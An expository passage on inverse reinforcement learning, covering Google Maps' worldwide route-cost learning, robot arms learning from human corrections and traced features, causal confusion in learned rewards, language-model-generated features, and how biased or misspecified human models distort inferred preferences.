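Training is the expensive part. Maximum-entropy IRL needs a backward pass over the map for each trip's destination, repeated until the totals settle. Maximum margin planning needs only the cheapest path, which is quick to find, but it copes badly with noisy drivers. Barnes and colleagues combined the two in receding horizon inverse planning. For each recorded trip, the method works as follows:

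1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to find the lowest cost of reaching the destination from every segment.
2. Starting from those values, apply the maximum-entropy backward update H times. Each update accounts for noisy choices one step further ahead.
3. From each segment on the recorded trip, follow the resulting noisy policy for H steps, then take the cheapest path to the destination.
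4. Repeat step 3, but with the driver's actual turn as the first step.
5. Raise the cost of roads that appear more often in step 3, and lower the cost of roads that appear more often in step 4.

The designer chooses the horizon H. Suppose a direct road from A to B costs 2.5, and another road from A leads to a junction M at cost 1. From M, one road goes to B at cost 2, and another goes to a junction N at cost 1. Two roads lead from N to B, each at cost 1. The three routes through M therefore each cost 3 in total.

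| H | Probability of the direct road | Equivalent method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Maximum margin planning |
| 1 | 62% | Bayesian IRL |
| 2 | 45% | – |
| 3 or more | 35% | Maximum-entropy IRL |

With H = 0 there is no noise, and the driver takes the lowest-cost route. This matches maximum margin planning exactly only if the costs include the margin. With H = 1 the driver makes a noisy choice at A but values each road by the best route beyond it, as in Bayesian IRL. With H = 2 the model also counts the two ways out of M, and with H = 3 it counts all three routes through M, as maximum-entropy IRL does. No route here has more than three steps, so a larger H changes nothing. On a real map, where drivers can go in circles, only an infinite H gives the full maximum-entropy model.

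In tests on nine metropolitan areas, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Ten steps cover roughly a kilometre or more of an average drive. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people plan similarly, considering many options nearby and approximating the rest of the route.

The accuracy results are weak evidence for that idea. With the best kind of cost, the new method exactly matched 50.3% of test drives, compared with 50.1% for maximum-entropy IRL (p = 0.051) and 49.9% for Bayesian IRL. On two-wheelers, the next-best method was Bayesian IRL (p = 0.122). The paper marks both leads as significant, though neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Allowing for noise at all made a larger difference. With linear costs, maximum margin planning matched 42.4% of drives, slightly fewer than the hand-tuned baseline, while the two older methods that allow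 for noise each matched 45.2%.

A finite horizon also avoids a failure in maximum-entropy IRL. Suppose a driver can circle back to the same corner in two ways, each of cost c. Every extra lap doubles the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by e⁻ᶜ, so Z is finite only if c is above ln 2, about 0.69. Otherwise Z is infinite and the model predicts that the driver never arrives. Barnes and colleagues saw training become unstable when costs came close to zero, and proved the general condition under which this happens. They kept maximum-entropy IRL working by choosing starting values, step sizes and stopping rules carefully.

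### Training on the whole world

The standard backward pass starts with a weight of zero everywhere except at the destination, so it needs at least as many updates as there are steps across the map. The weights of the lowest-cost paths, used in step 1, start closer to the final answer. This change alone made maximum-entropy IRL 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

Barnes and colleagues also divided the world into regions and trained a separate cost for each. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that a region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because it has to contain every reasonable route between the ends of its trips. A cost trained in Barcelona was 9.1% less accurate in Syracuse, New York, than the local one, though a cost trained in Nottingham did slightly better in Barcelona than Barcelona's own. Differences between the regional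 costs don't necessarily come from local tastes. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of IRL for travel, that a learned reward can also reflect a city's particular opportunities, its congestion or faults in its sensors.

The last speedup comes from compressing the map. The program stores the road network as a table with enough columns for the junction with the most exits, so most of the table is empty. Splitting the largest junctions into smaller ones reduces the number of columns without losing information. Merging a segment that has only one exit with the next segment reduces the number of rows. Merging adds the two segments' features together, which is exact for a linear cost and approximate for a neural network. Together the two changes made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on the routes. The final worldwide model still took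 1.4 years of graphics processor time, spread over many machines.

Several other ideas failed. The backward pass is equivalent to finding the main eigenvector of a matrix, but the standard solver that Barnes and colleagues tried was numerically unstable. If each segment costs 1, a segment 100 steps from the destination has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is smaller than the rounding error of the weights near the destination. Yet the driver's choice of turn at that segment depends on the ratio of these tiny numbers. Working with logarithms solves the problem, but the solver had no logarithmic version. Solving the forward pass directly was faster on maps of up to about 10,000 nodes but no better on larger ones. Storing only the connections that exist, instead of a padded table, was 50 times slower.

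They also rejected the simpler approach of learning to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already offers, because the route the driver took is often not among them.

### What the features leave out

The comparison covers a linear cost, a neural network, and a separate weight for every road segment. All started from a hand-tuned baseline, the predicted travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A route counts as an exact match only if it is identical to the driver's. Overlap is the percentage of all segments on either route that the two routes share. The table gives the results for maximum-entropy IRL in the nine test areas, with the number of parameters in the worldwide version of each cost.

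| Cost | Parameters | Exact match, driving | Overlap, driving | Negative log-likelihood, driving | Exact match, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | – | 40.3% | 65.7% | – | 45.1% |
| Hand-tuned baseline | – | 42.7% | 68.2% | – | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.2% | 69.4% | 4.44 | 49.1% |
| Network | 144,000 | 45.4% | 68.6% | 3.73 | 49.6% |
| Per-road weights | 360 million | 49.2% | 70.9% | 26.75 | 54.0% |
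| Network and per-road weights | 360 million | 50.1% | 70.6% | 2.89 | 54.9% |

Replacing the linear cost with a network gained 0.2 percentage points on driving routes, while giving each road its own weight gained 4.0. This is not a strong test of deep networks in general, because the network had only two hidden layers of 18 units. It also used features that engineers had already chosen, whereas the Oxford network had to detect obstacles from laser readings. But a larger network using the same features could not have matched the full gain from per-road weights. It would still assign the same cost to two roads with identical features, even if drivers use one and avoid the other, while per-road weights allow those costs to differ.

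The per-road weights corrected some errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a large gate, so the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it, so the learned weights favoured the gated road. In Spokane, Washington, they penalised a segment that the map showed as drivable although posts blocked it. Barnes and colleagues found these examples by looking for the largest weights, so we can't tell from them how much of the four-point gain came from correcting errors and how much from real preferences.

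Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *R4*, found something similar with a different method at Amap, a Chinese navigation service. They trained a model on 29.7 million trips in Beijing to predict whether a user would leave the chosen route. They scored it by how often it rated a trip that left the route as riskier than one that didn't. The full model scored 76.1%. It scored 74.4% without the part that learned about individual roads from their identity numbers, and 75.6% without a deep network that used the roads' recorded attributes. The roads whose learned descriptions matched their recorded attributes least included one 3 metres wide but listed as 6, one closed for construction but listed as open, and a private village road.

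A weight fitted to one road gives no information about any other, so per-road weights can't help with a new road or a region without trips. Barnes and colleagues penalised each weight in proportion to its size, which keeps it at zero unless the trips provide enough evidence to change it. Where the weight is zero, the cost depends only on the features.

### Good routes with poor probabilities

The per-road weights gave much better routes than the linear cost, but their negative log-likelihood was higher by 22.3. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities they assigned to drivers' actual routes was about five billion times lower.

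Both results are possible because the cheapest route depends only on which cost is lowest, while the probabilities also depend on the scale of the costs. Suppose a driver chooses between two routes and takes the one that costs 0.5 more. The negative log-likelihood of that choice is 0.97. Multiplying both costs by ten leaves the cheapest route unchanged but raises the negative log-likelihood to 5.0, because the model now gives the driver's choice a probability below 1%. A linear cost or a network can correct the scale by adjusting a few parameters, whereas per-road weights would have to change on every road, and a penalty discourages those changes. This difficulty probably explains much of the problem, since adding the network lowered the measured negative log-likelihood to 2.89.

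An app that displays only the lowest-cost route doesn't need good probabilities. But a system that guesses a driver's destination, as in Pittsburgh, or that must estimate its own confidence, could not rely on this model. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026) address the problem of scale in a study of drivers in Seoul, *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*. They learn a cost for each trip by comparing the lowest-cost route with the one the driver took, and use observed travel times to keep the costs on a realistic scale. Their costs also depend on the driver's past habits, a form of personalisation that Barnes and colleagues had suggested as a next step.

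### The worldwide result

Barnes and colleagues' final driving model used receding horizon inverse planning with both the network and per-road weights. Worldwide, it exactly matched 49.6% of drives, compared with 38.9% for the fastest route and 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline, a relative gain of 15.9% over the baseline. Average overlap rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. The gain ranged from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto.

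The relative gain for two-wheelers was 24.1%, from 44.8% to 55.6%. Barnes calls this figure global too, but it comes from the test areas, because two-wheeler data was not available worldwide. The hand-tuned penalties matched slightly fewer two-wheeler routes than the plain fastest route did.

According to Barnes, the model also brought improvements for users in live A/B experiments, which compare the new and old versions of a service on different users. The announcement describes the Nottingham gate but gives no figures from those experiments.

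### When the app advises the demonstrators

All the demonstrations come from trips in active navigation mode. Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone* explains that Google starts collecting turn-by-turn navigation data shortly after the user taps Start. By then the driver has seen the app's suggestions and is following spoken or displayed directions, so the recorded route depends on both the driver's choices and the app's suggestions.

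This can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose that 60% of drivers follow whatever the app recommends, and that among those who decide for themselves, 70% take a quiet route and 30% take a main road. If the app recommends the main road, 72% of recorded trips use it (the 60% who follow the advice, plus 30% of the other 40%). Fitting a noisy-optimiser model with β = 1 to these trips gives the main road the lower cost, by ln(72/28), or 0.94. Fitting it only to drivers who decide for themselves would give the quiet route the lower cost, by 0.85. After retraining, the app recommends the main road again. If it had started by recommending the quiet route, 88% of trips would have used that route, and the app would have kept recommending it. With these preferences, an app that starts by recommending the main road will keep doing so if more than 29% of drivers follow its advice.

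Nobody knows how strongly navigation suggestions influenced the routes in Google's data. In the Amap study, after Cheng and colleagues excluded users who changed destination or stopped for fuel, users left their chosen route on 33% of trips. They followed it on the rest, though many may have wanted that route anyway. Kim, Kang and Sohn say it is inherently difficult to tell how much navigation services guided a given trip. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (2026), which learns several cost functions for navigation, warns that users tend to follow the top-ranked route, so their trips are often biased. Tran and colleagues object to the Google study directly on these grounds, arguing that routes selected by a platform need not reveal what the population prefers. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences,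 but they attribute this to noisy and suboptimal routes.

The bias probably did not create the 15.9% gain. If the app's advice resembled the hand-tuned baseline, drivers who followed it would have raised the baseline's score. To beat the baseline, the learned cost had to predict trips where drivers went another way, as they did through the gate in Nottingham. The bias is a greater concern once the app uses the learned cost, because drivers who follow its advice produce trips that match it. Its match rate can then rise even if its routes are no better.

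Recommender systems in general have this problem, because their users' choices become the data for the next round of training. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) concludes that researchers still don't fully understand these feedback loops, and calls for measuring their effects each time a system is retrained. For routes, one remedy would be to vary the recommendation at random and include it in the model. In the example, the log-odds of taking the quiet route are −0.94 when the app recommends the main road and +1.99 when it recommends the quiet one. The average, 0.52, is lower than the drivers' preference of 0.85 but has the right sign.

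### A matching route may not be a better one

Even without this bias, an exact match shows only that the app predicted what a driver did. A suggested route counts as wrong if it uses a faster road the driver didn't know about, and a driver's habitual route counts as correct even if it is slow.

Amap tested its recommendations on live users and measured how often they left the route. They left it on 46% of trips when the app recommended the shortest route, 41% with the fastest, and 36% with the learned ranking. The learned ranking's routes were estimated to take 52 seconds longer on average than the fastest routes, but they had lower tolls and used fewer kilometres of highway. This test is better evidence than a match with past trips because the users had received the recommendations, although staying on a route doesn't prove that no better one was available.

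*Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) points out that directions which make sense for one driver can create chaos when an app sends too many drivers down the same roads. The Google model treats the travel time on each road as fixed, so its costs do not include any delay that its own recommendations might cause.

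## A robot arm corrected by hand: when the cost lacks a feature

Google could make up for missing features by giving each road its own weight, because it had millions of trips from which to learn those weights. A person teaching a robot arm may push it only once. With so little data, the robot needs a cost function with only a few features, and an engineer has to choose them without knowing everything the person will care about.

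Suppose the robot in the cup example has no laptop feature. The person still takes the long route eight times in ten, but the robot's cost is only v times the length, which is 2v for the short route and 3v for the long one. The odds of taking the long route over the short one are exp(−βv), and with β = 1 they equal the observed 4 only if v ≈ −1.39. The robot therefore infers that people like long routes. This cost predicts the ten trips as well as the true one does, but the robot would still take the long route in a room with no laptop.

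An engineer could rule this out by not letting v be negative. The best fit is then v = 0, which makes both routes equally likely, so a fairly consistent person appears to choose at random. If the engineer instead fixes v at 1 and estimates β, the best value of β is also zero. (Abbeel and Ng's bound on the loss from imperfect features is little comfort here, because it is only tight when the features miss something minor.)

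### A low β as a warning

Most methods fix β in advance. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposed that a robot arm instead estimate how relevant a person's push is to its features, and learn cautiously when the relevance is low. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates β along with the weights and treats a low β as a sign that its features cannot explain the person's behavior.

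Since β and the weights enter the formula only as a product, they fix the length of the weight vector at 1. In the two-room version of the cup example, weights of 1.39 and 2.77 become 0.45 and 0.89, with β = 3.10. The robot starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of weights and β, and updates them after each demonstration ξ:

P(w, β | ξ) ∝ P(w, β) × exp(−β w·f(ξ)) / Z(w, β)

If some set of weights explains the demonstration well, the robot assigns more probability to that set together with a high β. If no set does, the demonstration is very unlikely under a high β, so probability shifts to low values of β. At a low β, the demonstration provides almost no evidence about the weights, so the robot's beliefs about them barely change. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask for help, or ignore the input and carry on.

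Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features measured speed, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The researchers considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and approximated Z with 1,500 sample trajectories. When they asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations, taken one at a time, gave a high β for the right weights. When they then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the features measured, the probability spread across all the weights at the lowest values of β, as intended.

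The warning can also fail. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies happened to keep it away from the laptop too. The robot became confident that they cared about the laptop, so it gave no warning. The robot can also raise false alarms. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, while the best trajectory under the robot's feature drops to the table at once and stays there. A single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature, so the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the preference clearly. More generally, the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a person whose errors don't follow the noisy-optimiser formula.

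### Learning less from a push

When someone pushes the arm during a task, the robot has to respond almost immediately, so it has no time for the full calculation. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β from how much effort the person appears to have wasted:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in the push, and λ is the weight the person is assumed to put on effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table, with k = 7 and λ = 1. If a person pushes the cup down with strength 3.1 when 3 would have been enough, β is 5.7. Another person twists the gripper to bring the cup upright, which also lowers it slightly. If the twist has strength 5 and a push of strength 3 would have lowered the cup as much, β is 0.22.

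The researchers recorded single pushes from 12 more people to learn which values of β are typical when the robot has the relevant feature and when it lacks it. From this the robot estimates the probability p that its features explain a new push, and updates its weights by

w′ = w − αp(f(ξ_pushed) − f(ξ_planned))

where α is the step size and ξ_pushed is the planned trajectory after the push has bent it. Pushing the cup down reduces the height count, so the weight on height rises. At p = 1 this is the standard update, and at p = 0 the weights don't change.

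In the main study, 12 participants corrected the arm in four tasks. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each kind of mistake, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. When the feature was missing, the robot's trajectory was significantly closer to the desired one if the robot estimated β than if it always made the full update (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods did not detectably differ. Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, when the robot estimated β. They did not rate it as better at completing the task, which is unsurprising because a robot that ignores a push to hold the cup upright still holds it at the wrong angle.

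### Tracing the missing feature

To fix the angle, the robot has to learn the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot ask the person for a new feature when β falls below the threshold. The person answers with feature traces, movements from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person puts the gripper above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

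A small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns the feature φ from these traces. It takes the positions of the arm's joints and nearby objects, and returns a number between 0 and 1. For any two states on a trace, the earlier one, s, should have a higher value than the later one, s′. People don't move perfectly, so the method treats this ordering as a noisy choice:

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

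Training makes the observed orderings as likely as possible. It also brings the values at the starts of all traces closer together, and does the same for the ends. A trace of 39 states, the average in the main experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces supply more than 7,000 comparisons. The robot then adds the new feature to its cost with a starting weight of zero, and uses the original push to set the weight.

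Bobu and colleagues compared this method with maximum-entropy IRL using a deep cost. In each of three tasks, the robot knew one relevant feature and one irrelevant feature, but lacked a second relevant feature. The deep cost could also use the known features, and it learned from full demonstrations that the researchers had chosen to be informative. They used as many demonstrations as traces, although the demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 states. The cost with the traced feature was closer to the true cost at every amount of data, and its error fell steadily as the number of traces grew. The deep cost's error showed no such trend up to ten demonstrations. With ten traces, the traced feature also led to better trajectories than the deep cost did with ten demonstrations.

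One reason is that traces include states that a good demonstration avoids. Nobody demonstrating how to carry coffee safely holds it over the laptop, so a deep cost gets little direct evidence about that position, just as the Milton Keynes cost maps got little about stairs. A trace also has to convey only what matters, while a demonstration has to convey how much it matters as well.

Twelve newcomers to the method then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Costs built from them still beat the deep cost, even though it had learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But most participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. A person who pushes a robot away because it feels uncomfortable may not know how to trace "comfort". *Inducing Structure in Reward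 Learning by Learning Features* (2022) applies the same approach before deployment. People teach features one at a time, then demonstrate how to combine them.

### Properties that merely accompany success

Costs built from hand-made features tend to fail because they leave out something the human cares about. A neural network that receives every measurement can represent a preference nobody thought to list, but it tends to fail by basing its cost on irrelevant things that happen to accompany good behaviour in the data.

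This problem affected even the small feature networks. When Bobu and colleagues gave them both positions and orientations, 36 numbers in all, the networks picked up accidental correlations, and some of the learned features became much worse. The researchers got better results by training on either positions or orientations alone. For a feature about passing between two objects, reducing the input from 27 numbers to the nine relevant ones let the network learn details it had missed.

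Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used the noisy-optimiser formula to learn rewards from comparisons of paired trajectories, so their evidence bears on IRL only indirectly. For each of three simulated tasks, they gave the networks 52,326 comparisons and all the information needed to compute the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

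| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Let x be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth. In front of the face, x equals the distance to the mouth, so a cost of x predicts those comparisons perfectly. Behind the mouth, x is negative, so the cost keeps falling as the spoon moves past the person's face. The network had learned a cost close to x, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head, and even behind it.

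The learned reward scored the bad policy trained on it above the good one (277 against 124 in the feeding task), so poor policy training doesn't explain the failures. Removing irrelevant inputs helped a great deal in the reaching task, where the robot had learned to fold its arm and spin. Accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted which rewards would work, because those comparisons came from the same kinds of trajectories as the training data and shared their accidental patterns.

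*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) defines a correlation in IRL as spurious if a reward that relies on it stops working when the starting states or the dynamics change. Demonstrations from varied conditions can expose such correlations, because they may hold in one setting but not in another.

### When the person saw more than the record

Sometimes the relevant information is missing from the data, so neither an engineer nor a network can build a feature from it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the record omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL with β = 1 assigns B a reward that is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than A's for every patient, and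 treats the doctors' choices of A as mistakes. A planner using this reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

Their method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to make sense. It first fits a reward to the recorded data and holds that reward fixed. It then adjusts the reward separately for each patient's history, penalizing large adjustments, so that the doctors' actions look close to optimal. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing, but doesn't identify it.

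In a simulated navigation task, one hidden choice between left and right required an average adjustment of 1.2, and two independent hidden choices required 2.7. The researchers also used intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. With only the time as input, ordinary IRL matched 54.8% of the clinicians' actions, and the average adjustment was 13.7. The adjustment was almost the same, 13.6, after they added variables that predicted little. With all 14 recorded clinical variables, IRL matched 63.2% of the actions, and the adjustment fell to 5.6.

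The adjustments raised the match to about 90% in all three cases, but this is weak evidence that information is missing, because the method fits the adjustments separately to each patient's history. The interpretation also assumes that the clinicians acted nearly optimally. If two doctors disagree about identical patients, the method will count their disagreement as missing information.

### Language models as a source of features

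In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a person has to move the arm to teach each feature. Language models offer an easier way, and researchers have used them to add or remove features since at least 2024. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the whole reward as code, which an evolutionary search improves using expert trajectories. Policies trained on these rewards performed well on simulated control and phone-use tasks. A person reading the code may notice a signed distance where an absolute one belongs, an error that is much harder to spot in a network's parameters.

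*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) addresses accidental correlations. A robot hands over a mug near a laptop and a person, and its state consists of 19 numbers. A language model selects the numbers that matter for a given instruction, such as to stay away from the laptop. The method then trains a neural network to predict the cost from demonstrations, with a penalty if the predicted cost changes when random noise alters any of the other numbers. A network that received the instruction but was trained without this penalty needed up to 4.7 times as much data. On a real arm, the gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 45% smaller with Masked IRL than with that network, and 59% smaller when the relevant numbers were selected perfectly.

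With clear instructions, the language model found all the relevant numbers, but about a fifth of those it selected were irrelevant. With vague instructions, such as "stay away", nearly half were irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues reduced that share to about 30% by having another language model compare the demonstration with the most direct path and work out what the person was avoiding. The penalty also tolerates errors better than deleting the unselected numbers does, because the network can still use a number that the language model wrongly left out.

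*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to edit a list of features after each typed correction. If someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, the model can add a feature for distance to the laptop, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove a feature about an irrelevant bowl. The model also writes the code that computes each new feature. FLEX then uses maximum-entropy IRL to infer the features' weights from demonstrations. The table gives results from a simulated grid, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best.

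| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only removes features from a long list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Rewrites the list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed these scenarios around FLEX's three kinds of edit, which favours it. But it also did well with corrections from 12 people, who rated it better at understanding their intent than the methods that only add or only remove features. The participants watched a simulated arm because some of the other methods produced erratic movements that would have been unsafe on a real one. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, so it works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. It also uses language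 only to choose features, so if a person asks the robot to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX doesn't use the request to raise the weight on that distance.

A feature can also be on the list but barely affect the demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and forgets about the laptop. They give each feature its own rationality parameter βᵢ, so the probability of a trajectory depends on the products βᵢwᵢ. If the product for the laptop is close to zero, the person may not care about the laptop (wᵢ = 0) or may not have been paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0), and we can't tell which from the demonstrations.

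Their robot looks for features whose values vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. A language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about. The robot then names the feature it is unsure of, asks for new demonstrations, and assigns them a high βᵢ for that feature. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, naming the feature improved the learned reward's score by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed the person what it had learned so far. These differences are statistically significant but small. The robot always named the right feature in the study, so the results don't include the effect of a wrong guess.

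## Demonstrators with systematic biases: when the noise model is wrong

A robot can have every feature it needs and still infer the wrong cost if its model of human error is wrong. The noisy-optimiser model treats mistakes as random slips, which largely cancel out over many demonstrations. But people also repeat the same mistakes. They underestimate how long a job will take, overestimate their control over chance events, and give in to treats they meant to avoid. These errors don't cancel out, so a method that models only random slips will attribute them to preferences.

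Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a diner values a vegetarian café 0.69 (ln 2) more than a doughnut shop or 0.69 less. With β = 1, a noisy optimiser picks the better place two times in three. The diner really prefers the café, but gives in to temptation and eats doughnuts on two days out of three. The robot therefore grows more confident in the wrong answer as it gets more data, giving the truth a probability of one in three after three days and about one in a thousand after thirty.

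### Passing the doughnut shop

This diner comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015). They explain the lapse by hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. The value falls steeply over the first few steps and slowly after that, so a person's preference between two rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

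Suppose k = 1. Doughnuts bring a reward of 10 at once and −8 one step later, while the café brings 4 at once and 4 one step later. The doughnut shop is three steps from the start, and the café is two steps beyond it.

| | Undiscounted total | Value from the start | Value at the doughnut shop's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shop | 2 | 0.90 | 6.00 |
| Café | 8 | 1.24 | 2.33 |

The diner sets out for the café and ends up eating doughnuts. Evans and colleagues call this planner naive, because it does not foresee its own change of mind. A sophisticated planner foresees that it would change its mind at the door and looks for another route. If a detour around the shop adds two steps, the café is worth 0.94 from the start, slightly more than the doughnuts on the direct route, so the sophisticated diner takes the detour.

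Their method jointly infers from a diner's movements how much they value each restaurant, how strongly they discount, how noisy their choices are, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and which restaurants they believe are open. In one test, the diner ate doughnuts in two episodes and took a detour to the café in the third. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the detour as noise.

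The diner is invented and has no known true preference, so Evans and colleagues compared the method's answers with people's judgements. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% (±7 points) thought the diner preferred the café, which is consistent with an even split. The evidence was clearer from another 120 people, who first saw the diner go to the café twice and knew that the diner had accurate information. They rated temptation as the best explanation for a later stop at the doughnut shop. Without that background, people more often suggested that the diner preferred that shop or did not know about a closer one. The method also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency, which fits the route only for a narrow range of preferences.

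### Too many similar routes

The noise model can also be wrong about people who have no particular bias, because it counts near-identical trajectories as separate options. Bobu and colleagues correct this by dividing each trajectory's weight by N(ξ), a smoothed count of the trajectories with similar features:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C(ξ)) / N(ξ)

In the cup example, each of the three long versions has an N of about 3, so together they count as one route and the estimate of w returns from 1.29 to 2.39.

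They tested this on 77 people choosing a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. The other 37 participants saw the same map with two more good paths on the right, and 41% went left. For this second map, the uncorrected formula predicts 23%, and the corrected one predicts no change from 47.5%. The result clearly rules out the uncorrected prediction, but the sample is too small to confirm the corrected one.

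With the uncorrected formula, a robot also learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from an isolated one. Twelve people taught a robot arm to carry a mug, and the researchers repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative trajectories. With one demonstration and up to 100 samples, the corrected formula gave more consistent answers about the laptop. When they pooled all twelve demonstrations, the uncorrected formula was more consistent, probably because the same few isolated demonstrations dominated every time. Consistent answers may still be wrong, and because the demonstrators were real people, the researchers had no true cost to check the answers against.

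### What a wrong human model costs

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people using eight kinds of irrational planner, each made by changing one part of the equation that an optimal planner uses to value states. Some planners were too optimistic, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some valued only the best moment of an experience. The planners acted in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible rewards, and a robot computed the exact posterior over those rewards.

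When the robot knew the planner's exact bias, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could, at some strength, be more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. A perfectly rational person may act the same way under many different rewards, like the person who always goes round the laptop, whether it matters a little or a lot. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them. Drivers who planned three steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road, but only if they cared enough about speed. Identifying the reward required 1.386 nats of information, of which the robot gained 0.696 from the three-step driver and 0.004 from the seven-step driver.

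This benefit disappears if the robot has the wrong model. When the robot assumed that every planner was a noisy optimiser, its conclusions could be worse than the prior it started with, as with the diner. Having the right model mattered much more than which bias the planner had. But in many cases, a robot that knew the kind of bias and misjudged its strength still did better than one that assumed random noise. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly, though they did not test this.

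Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, even an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any recording of continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, except for narrow spikes of extra probability at the recorded actions. These spikes can make the recording fit a very different reward, and the squared error in the reward parameters then exceeds half the largest possible value.

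A real person's habits are unlikely to line up with a recording in this way. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the KL divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions, averaged over the states the person visits. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change, for both the person and the model. This constant exists only if, once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again.

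In the cup example, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the weights we consider, where p is the probability of the long route. If p stays between 20% and 80%, c is 0.16, and the squared error is at most 12.5 times D. If p can reach 99%, the factor is about 200, so the guarantee is weakest for very consistent people. The bound is on the squared error, so with a factor of 12.5, a divergence of 0.01 still allows w to be off by 0.35.

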